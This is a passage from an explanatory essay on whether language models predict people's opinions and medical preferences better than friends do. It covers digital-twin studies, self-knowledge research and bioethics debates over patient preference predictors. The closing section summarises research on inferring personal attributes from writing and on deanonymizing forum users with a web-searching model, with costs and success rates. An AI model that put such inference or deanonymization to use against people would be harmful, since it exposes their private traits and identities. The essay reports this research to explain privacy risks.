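Peng and colleagues objected that the first version of Park's study made it hard to judge how different the interviews were from the test questions. In the revision, Park's team addressed much of this objection by checking all 54,694 pairings of an interview question with a survey question. But they withheld fewer survey answers from the model than before. In the 2024 version, they withheld all answers in the same category as the question being predicted, and GPT-4o reached a normalised accuracy of 76 per cent from survey and game answers, compared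 with 85 per cent from interviews. In the revision, they withheld only the answers to the questions being predicted, and the model was as accurate with survey answers as with interviews. The improvement could reflect a better model, but related answers from the same category may account for some of it.

That would be a problem for someone who wants to predict answers on completely new subjects. It matters less when comparing a model with a partner, who may also have heard the person's views on closely related questions. For that comparison, researchers need to describe how closely the model's data relates to the questions being predicted, since "500 facts about a person" could mean 500 personality items or the person's answers to most of an opinion survey.

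The choice of measure explains some of the disagreement too. Toubia and colleagues reported that digital twins built from Twin-2K-500 were 88 per cent as accurate as people's own repeated answers, while Peng and colleagues, using twins of the same people, reported an average correlation of about 0.2. Ahn and colleagues attribute the contrast to scoring, because predictions near the average answer can score well on accuracy but not on correlation across people. The measure can't explain all of the disagreement, because Park and colleagues' model matched people's exact answers 13.5 points more often than guessing the most common answer did.

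The evidence that older models caused the poor results is weak. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek, and none did better overall than GPT-4.1. In the life-preferences study, the correlation was the same for GPT-5.4 with reasoning as for o3, an OpenAI model from 2025. In Park and colleagues' study, predictions from the interview scored about 11 points higher than predictions from demographics with GPT-4o, and 9 points higher with Opus 5.5. These two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the later test left out the 27 questions most like the interview, but personal data already improved the older model's predictions.

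The revision also directly checks one of the Columbia findings. With only demographics, Opus 5.5 behaved much as GPT-4.1 had. Its answers matched its default answers, the ones it gave for no particular person, 75 per cent of the time, and matched the actual person's only 61 per cent of the time. With the interview and survey answers, it matched its default answers 64 per cent of the time and the person's 73 per cent of the time. A recent model with closely related data can therefore move well away from its default answers and towards the individual's.

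Organising the same data differently might also improve predictions. *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (2026) sorts a person's answers into background, ways of making decisions, and preferences. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) describes a system that learns which of a person's answers should influence each prediction. In that project, no alternative method that used the full list of answers beat the plain list in both rounds of testing. Both projects used small versions of GPT-5.4, which may have more trouble than larger models finding the relevant answers among hundreds.

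*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement* (2026) cautions against treating the low correlations found so far as a limit on every possible digital twin. The most useful next test would give Opus 5.5 or a stronger model the Columbia profiles and the same new questions. The minimum target would be the de-meaned R² of 9.0 per cent that ridge regression reached from those profiles. A new model that scored no better than GPT-4.1's 4.4 per cent would still be missing information that a much simpler method can find.

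## What beating a friend does and does not show

Suppose a careful study found that a language model predicted people's opinions better than their friends did. It would be tempting to conclude that the model knows those people better than their friends do. That conclusion follows only if five other claims are true:

1. The model and the friend both had a fair chance to do well.
2. The model's score reflects the individual, not the average person.
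3. The person's own answer is the right standard.
4. The model would do equally well on new topics and at later dates.
5. Predicting someone's answers amounts to understanding them.

### Did both have a fair chance?

In the comparisons so far, the model has usually had information or training that the friend lacked, such as a summary of Dan Shipper's therapy session or thousands of completed questionnaires. Most people never find out how accurate their guesses about their friends are. A friend who fills in 100 items as a favour may also hurry through the last 30. But friends remember years of conversations that no researcher could put in a prompt.

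A fairer test would let the friend read the same diary as the model, and would add a stranger who has read it too. These invented scores, out of 100 items, illustrate what such a test could reveal:

| Predictor | Without the diary | With the diary |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | 70 | 77 |
| Stranger | 58 | 69 |
| Model | 60 | 75 |

The model beats the friend by five points when only the model has the diary, but the friend wins by two when both have it. A headline would probably report the first comparison. The model still beats the stranger, who has only the diary, by six points, so it makes better use of the text than that person does. Real friends might gain much less from a diary, because they might mostly keep to their own answers, as surrogates did when they saw a model's predictions.

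Unequal information is only a partial objection. It counts against the claim that the model is a better judge of people than a friend is, but not against the claim that the model had more information about the person. Someone who has read a woman's diary does know things about her that her friend doesn't.

An unequal comparison, in which the model has information the friend lacks, can also be the one that matters in practice. Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, opposes using language models to predict patients' choices, but accepts that no person could feasibly read all of a patient's messages and emails. A hospital that had to choose between a model with those messages and a relative without them would want to know which was right more often.

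### Does the score reflect the individual?

Earlier results give good reason to doubt that a model that beats a friend has picked up more about the person, since much of models' accuracy comes from predicting popular answers, and they often capture little of what distinguishes one person from another. One test is whether the prediction would have been different for a different person. If a model predicts that a woman would want resuscitation, and would predict the same for almost anyone, it may be right without using any information specific to her.

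*Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots* (Starke and Jox, 2024) describes a version of this problem that relatives might not notice. A model fine-tuned on a patient's writing could use his favourite phrases but default to the most common opinion in its original training data. His family would recognise his voice and might assume the opinion was his too.

Earp and colleagues reply that this depends on how strongly fine-tuning changes the model, which only testing can show. Models given personal data in their prompts sometimes stayed close to their default answers and sometimes moved well away from them, but those results don't show what fine-tuning on one patient's writing would do.

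The best defence of the model is that friends take similar shortcuts. On political questions, Facebook friends did only a little better than if they had always assumed agreement. A researcher who discounts the answers a model could get from averages should therefore also discount those a friend could get by assuming agreement, because beating the model that way doesn't show that the friend knows the person better.

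### Is the person's own answer the right standard?

For a stated opinion it is, but friends are sometimes better judges of a personality trait than the person who has it.

In *Who Knows What About a Person* (2010), the psychologist Simine Vazire tested when people judge their own personalities better than others do, and when others judge them better. She had 165 participants rate themselves, and four friends and up to four strangers rated each of them. She expected people to judge themselves better on traits that are hard to observe, such as neuroticism, and others to judge them better on traits that people very much want to have or to avoid, such as intellect.

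To find out who was right, Vazire observed the participants in laboratory tasks, which gave her a measure independent of both sets of ratings. To measure anxiety, for example, she had them give a speech to a stern experimenter about what they liked and disliked about their bodies. Assistants then watched videos of the speeches for signs such as nervous hand and mouth movements.

In the National Humanities Center's *Bright Spots and Blind Spots in Self-Knowledge* (2010), Vazire reports that people judged their own anxiety and self-esteem more accurately than their friends did. Friends were more accurate about intelligence and creativity, and the two did not differ in accuracy on assertiveness and talkativeness.

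Vanity doesn't explain why friends judged people's intelligence more accurately than people judged their own. Vazire wrote for the Association for Psychological Science that some people overestimated themselves and others underestimated themselves, so self-ratings had almost no relationship to reality. People close to them often gave more flattering ratings, but still rated the smartest people highest.

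A model can beat a friend at predicting how a person rates herself and still be wrong about what she is like. Suppose a woman rates her own creativity at 2 out of 5, her friend rates it at 4, and laboratory tests support the friend's rating. A model that predicts 2 will beat the friend on the usual score, which measures agreement with the self-rating, even though the friend is right about how creative she is. People judge their own anxiety better than their friends do, so for anxiety, matching the self-rating is better evidence of accuracy.

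Studies of everyday behaviour also suggest that people are not always the best judges of themselves, though their findings differ in the details. In *Knowing Me, Knowing You*, Vazire and Mehl collected people's descriptions of their own behaviour and descriptions by their friends and relatives. They checked both against snippets of sound recorded over four days by a device the participants carried. The two were about equally accurate overall, but people were better at judging how much they argued, and friends and relatives were better at judging how often the participants went to class.

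An older study by Kolar and colleagues favoured acquaintances more strongly. According to W. W. Norton's *ACCURATE SELF-KNOWLEDGE*, acquaintances predicted behaviour better than people's own judgments did in nearly every comparison, including those for assertiveness and talkativeness, where Vazire found no difference. Beer and Vazire (2017) tested Vazire's theory again in *Evaluating the predictive validity of personality trait judgments* by recording 87 people over two days, and found modest effects. So it isn't certain which traits friends judge better, or by how much.

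A person's account of their own opinions is harder for a friend to correct. Vazire thinks people usually know their own preferences, hopes and fears better than anyone else does, although they sometimes get their preferences wrong. Also, no laboratory task reveals what someone really thinks about immigration.

A friend may still know something about a person's behavior that her survey answer doesn't show. She might say she would welcome a homeless shelter on her street, even though she signed a petition against the last one. A model that predicts this answer has correctly predicted only her stated opinion. A friend who predicts that she would oppose the shelter gets the survey question wrong but may well be right about what she would do.

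In medicine, even supporters of prediction don't treat the patient's likely choice as final. The philosopher Schwan asked whether a predictor should aim for the choice the patient would make or the one that best fits the patient's values. Earp and colleagues prefer the one that fits the patient's values. For example, they argue that if someone refuses an intravenous drug only because of a morbid fear of needles, doctors shouldn't withhold it for that reason once the person can no longer decide.

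That view is sensible, but the usual tests don't fit it, because they score predictions against the choices people state in hypothetical scenarios. If someone stated a refusal out of fear, a predictor that corrected for the fear would be marked wrong. A high score therefore doesn't establish that a predictor does what Earp and colleagues want.

### Would it work on new topics and later dates?

The *PRIMEX* survey found that personal data helps much less when the questions concern new subjects. A friend can also be unaware of the person's views on whole subjects, though friends and partners have usually heard about more subjects than a researcher's questionnaire covers.

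Changes in a person's views over time cause a different problem, which Marchegiani illustrates with an invented patient called Alice. For most of her life, Alice belonged to a church that teaches that withdrawing life support from paralysed people is a sin. She often repeated this view to her family and in public. Recently she told a close friend in private that she had begun to doubt it, but she kept giving her family the old view because she was afraid of being judged. Alice is now unconscious after a car crash and can't say what she wants.

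Marchegiani argues that a model fine-tuned on Alice's messages would probably repeat her old view because it appears far more often. The original proposal for such models included giving extra weight to important sources, but that wouldn't help here, because both views appear in private conversations with people close to her.

Alice's friend would do better than the model, but her family would make the same mistake, and a hospital would probably ask the family. The example therefore favours one well-informed friend, not human judgment in general. It also depends on fine-tuning. A model given the dated messages in its prompt might pick up the change of mind.

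Earp and colleagues point out that a model could use data from the past few weeks or months, when relatives may not have been in touch with the patient. That advantage lasts only while somebody keeps adding new data. Partners who live together keep learning about each other without anyone arranging it, although they don't always notice when the other has changed.

A researcher could test this by collecting a person's data, waiting a year, and asking the model and the partner to predict the person's new answers. The questions on which she had changed her mind would be the most informative. A two-week test, like those that measure self-consistency, can't replace this one.

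### Is predicting the same as understanding?

Starke and Jox think a surrogate should understand the reasons behind a patient's preferences, and that this understanding comes from a relationship with the patient. They also point to research in which language models took opposite positions depending on how researchers phrased the question. Doctors would stop consulting a relative whose answer about life support changed with the wording of the question.

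Earp and colleagues distinguish two meanings of understanding. In the first, which some theorists accept, a computer can understand a line of reasoning without being conscious. The second requires a conscious experience of grasping something, which language models probably don't have. Earp and colleagues argue that a useful predictor needs neither kind. If a grandfather would not want treatment if he were in a coma with less than a 25 per cent chance of recovery, it helps his family to know that, even if they don't know why.

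That works when the situation is the one Grandpa had in mind, but his reasons matter when the situation changes. Suppose a man says he would refuse to live in a nursing home. If he is worried about the cost to his children, he might accept once he learns that insurance will pay. If he can't bear the loss of privacy, the insurance will make no difference. Somebody who knows only his original answer can't tell whether he would change his mind.

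This suggests a practical test that doesn't require settling whether models are conscious. A researcher could change one detail of a scenario at a time and check whether the predictions change when the man's own answers do. They could also reword the question without changing its meaning and check that the predictions stay the same. Friends should take the same test, and some would probably do badly.

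Asking a model to explain its prediction is less reliable. Earp and colleagues imagine a model that supports its prediction about a patient, John, by citing an email he wrote. In it, he said he would never want to be kept alive in the condition a friend's father was in after a stroke. John's family could check that the email exists and consider whether he meant it, but the email might have had little influence on the prediction. Marchegiani notes that there is no reliable way to trace a fine-tuned model's output to a particular item in a patient's data.

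People usually mean more by "knowing" someone than predicting their answers. A friend who correctly predicts 70 of a woman's 100 answers may also know how to cheer her up, when to leave her alone and which subjects to avoid, none of which an opinion questionnaire measures.

### When accurate prediction is enough

The strongest case for using a model depends on the accuracy of its predictions, not on whether it can be said to know anybody. A survey company that wants to fill in a missing answer needs only a good estimate. If a relative guesses a hospital patient's wishes wrong, the patient may have an unwanted operation, however much the relative cares about them. Some patients have no relative or friend who could decide for them, and for these patients Earp and colleagues find it hard to think of a better alternative than a predictor.

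Doctors can also use predictions without claiming to reproduce the patient's choice. When nobody knows what a patient would have wanted, doctors often decide based on the patient's best interests. In *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement*, Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue that predictors could make these decisions faster, more accurate and more consistent, even if it were wrong to use impersonal information to work out what a particular patient would have chosen.

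Accuracy alone doesn't settle which predictor to use, because predictors can be wrong about different people. Suppose 80 of 100 patients would want a treatment and 20 would refuse it. A model that always predicts "yes" is right 80 per cent of the time, but all 20 patients who would refuse get treatment they don't want. Relatives who are right about three-quarters of each group are right 75 per cent of the time. They would impose unwanted treatment on five patients but deny it to 20 who wanted it. The relatives may be the better choice if the treatment is a painful operation with little chance of success, but the model is clearly better if the treatment is an antibiotic that would save the patient's life.

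### The dispute over personalised predictors

Bioethicists have debated many of these points in discussing the personalised patient preference predictor (P4), a fine-tuned model that Earp and colleagues proposed. It is meant to predict a patient's preferences accurately, and to base its predictions on the patient's own values rather than on statistics about similar people.

Marchegiani argues that a model fine-tuned on a patient's messages is bound to be either unnecessary or unhelpful. Suppose that a month before her crash, Alice messaged a friend that she could think of nothing worse than being paralysed, severely brain-damaged and dependent on a machine. The model might correctly predict that she would refuse life support, but her family could read the message themselves. They would also see when she wrote it, to whom, and whether she was joking, which the model would lose in fine-tuning.

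Now suppose Alice never wrote anything relevant. The model would still produce an answer, but it would have to rely on patterns from the population. The personalised version was meant to avoid such group statistics, and here they would look like evidence about Alice herself. Marchegiani thinks an openly statistical predictor is less misleading, because everybody knows what kind of evidence it uses.

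As an alternative, she proposes a "patient preference retriever", which would search a patient's messages and show the family relevant passages word for word, with dates and sources. The software would convert each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. It would then turn the doctor's question into two opposite statements, such as "I want to be kept alive with severe brain damage" and "I do not want to be kept alive with severe brain damage", and find the passages closest to each. The family and doctors would weigh the passages and decide.

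The sorting might need checking, because opposite statements about the same subject can get similar numbers. Privacy is a larger problem, as Marchegiani acknowledges. Exact quotations could reveal an affair or the secrets of a friend who wrote to the patient. She suggests that an impartial person bound by confidentiality could read the results first.

The main weakness of the argument is that there is often some evidence, but not enough to settle the question. The interviews in Park and colleagues' study, for example, gave some basis for inferring many answers they did not contain. A predictor might be useful for such questions, where several remarks together suggest an answer that no single remark gives.

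Marchegiani counts remarks about religion or attitudes to risk as relevant evidence, so her retriever could show those too. A relative would then have to work out what the remarks imply about wanting a ventilator, and relatives are often wrong about such preferences. A model might be more accurate, or it might do no better than guessing the popular answer, as happened with GPT-5 on the moral dilemmas.

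Marchegiani accepts that this is partly an empirical question. She wants researchers to compare the P4 with her retriever as well as with relatives, and thinks the P4 would need a sizeable lead to justify its lack of transparency. The comparison would also help show how much a friend gains from reading the model's evidence.

She is less convincing when she dismisses the evidence from Park and colleagues. She points out that their model had the interview in its prompt, and says that years of a patient's data probably wouldn't fit in one. But some models now accept several books' worth of text. She also mistakes the study's normalised accuracy for the share of correct answers.

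Her best arguments are about fine-tuning, which removes dates and makes it hard to trace an answer to its source. A model that quoted the original messages from its prompt would avoid much of these problems and start to resemble her retriever.

Earp and colleagues finished their latest review before Marchegiani's paper appeared, so it doesn't answer her directly, but it contains possible replies. They want relatives and doctors to use the P4 alongside other evidence, not to let it decide. They also welcome other ethicists' suggestion that the P4 could draft an advance directive, a document that records a person's treatment wishes, which the person could then correct while still able to. This would solve much of the problem for those who took part, because they could say whether the prediction was right.

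### Why accuracy may not be enough for autonomy

Suppose a waiter knows that a woman always orders the fish, and brings it without asking. He has correctly predicted what she would order, but she hasn't ordered it. The bioethicist Marco Annoni has a similar objection to the P4. In *Autonomy, self-determination and substitute judgement*, Marchegiani explains Annoni's (2025) view that doctors respect a patient's autonomy only if they follow a preference the patient expressed through an act of self-determination. Writing an advance directive is such an act, but a tendency that a model detects in old emails is not, even if it points to the right treatment.

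Annoni also argues that the opposite view would permit too much. If doing what a patient would probably want were enough to respect her autonomy, doctors could secretly give a placebo to a patient who is fully able to decide for herself, on the grounds that she would approve.

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025), in *Respecting formerly autonomous persons*, reply that the placebo would override a choice the patient could still make. When a patient is unconscious and can't choose, they say, doctors should look first for an advance directive and then for other evidence of her values. This respects her autonomy less fully than asking her would, but more than relying only on other people's view of what is good for her.

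They also argue that Annoni's standard is too strict, because under it, treating unconscious people in an emergency would violate their autonomy. This seems right, but predicting a person's choice still isn't equivalent to the person making it. Both sides agree that respecting autonomy takes more than satisfying someone's preferences, and Annoni accepts that a P4 could help relatives honour the patient's identity.

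Starke and Jox add that it matters who decides, because in their view only another autonomous person can fully respect someone's autonomy and take responsibility for the decision. They doubt that keeping a relative in charge would solve this. They argue that relatives would not feel able to disregard a model known to be more accurate, so its predictions would in practice determine the decision. In the study of 12 patients and their surrogates, the surrogates mostly did disregard the model. But they were answering hypothetical questions, and might have felt much more pressure to defer if they were making a real decision in hospital.

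The same reasoning applies to political opinions. A model might predict a woman's vote with near certainty, but that wouldn't give anyone the right to cast it for her.

### Why a model can threaten privacy without beating a friend

A friend usually knows someone's private views because that person chose to share them. Anyone can run a language model on the writing of thousands of strangers in a day. The risk to privacy therefore doesn't depend on whether the model is more accurate than a friend.

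An informal experiment in 2024 tested how much GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, could infer about people from essays they had written for the dating site OkCupid in 2012. The model read about 300 words from each essay and estimated the writer's gender, education, ethnicity, sexual orientation and age group. It was right about gender 86 per cent of the time, on a site where about 60 per cent of users were men. It also did better than the population averages on education and ethnicity, but not on age or sexual orientation.

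*SPARC* (2026) describes similar earlier work by Staab and colleagues, who used 520 real Reddit profiles and eight personal attributes. They found that models could infer such details without having memorised them from training data. A friend of these users would have got nearly all the answers right, but that would not have protected the users from a stranger with a model.

More recent systems can infer a person's traits and then find their name. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, collected the posts of 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers, then gave a summary of each person to a language model that could search the web. The model correctly identified 226 people (67 per cent), named the wrong person 25 times, and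 usually gave no name in the remaining cases.

These people were easier to find than most anonymous users because they had made no effort to hide. The same method identified nine of 33 scientists from partly redacted interviews, although the researchers had to judge for themselves whether the matches were right.

Lermen and colleagues say the danger comes mainly from lower costs, since a skilled investigator could use the same clues. Their searches cost $1 to $4 per person, so investigating 10,000 people would cost up to $40,000. A human investigator who needed three hours per person would take 30,000 hours, or about 15 years of full-time work. Few people would pay for that to find out who had criticised a company online.

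People struggle to protect themselves because they can't easily tell what their writing reveals. In *Beyond PII* (Wang, Taft and colleagues, 2025), 240 Americans read short texts and judged which personal details a language model could infer. They did only slightly better than chance. The researchers then told them which detail each text gave away and asked them to rewrite the text. The new versions prevented the inference only 28 per cent of the time. Paraphrasing, the most common approach, worked worst, while making the text vaguer or more general worked better. The texts were artificial and came from a dataset of details that models can infer reliably, so people might do better with ordinary messages.

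Inaccurate predictions can do harm too. Suppose an employer wants to avoid hiring people who support trade unions, and runs a model on the public posts of 1,000 applicants. If 200 of them support unions and the model is right about 70 per cent of both supporters and non-supporters, it will flag 140 supporters and 240 non-supporters. Most of the applicants the employer rejects would be turned down for an opinion they don't hold. Their friends could have corrected the mistake, but the employer would have no reason to ask them.
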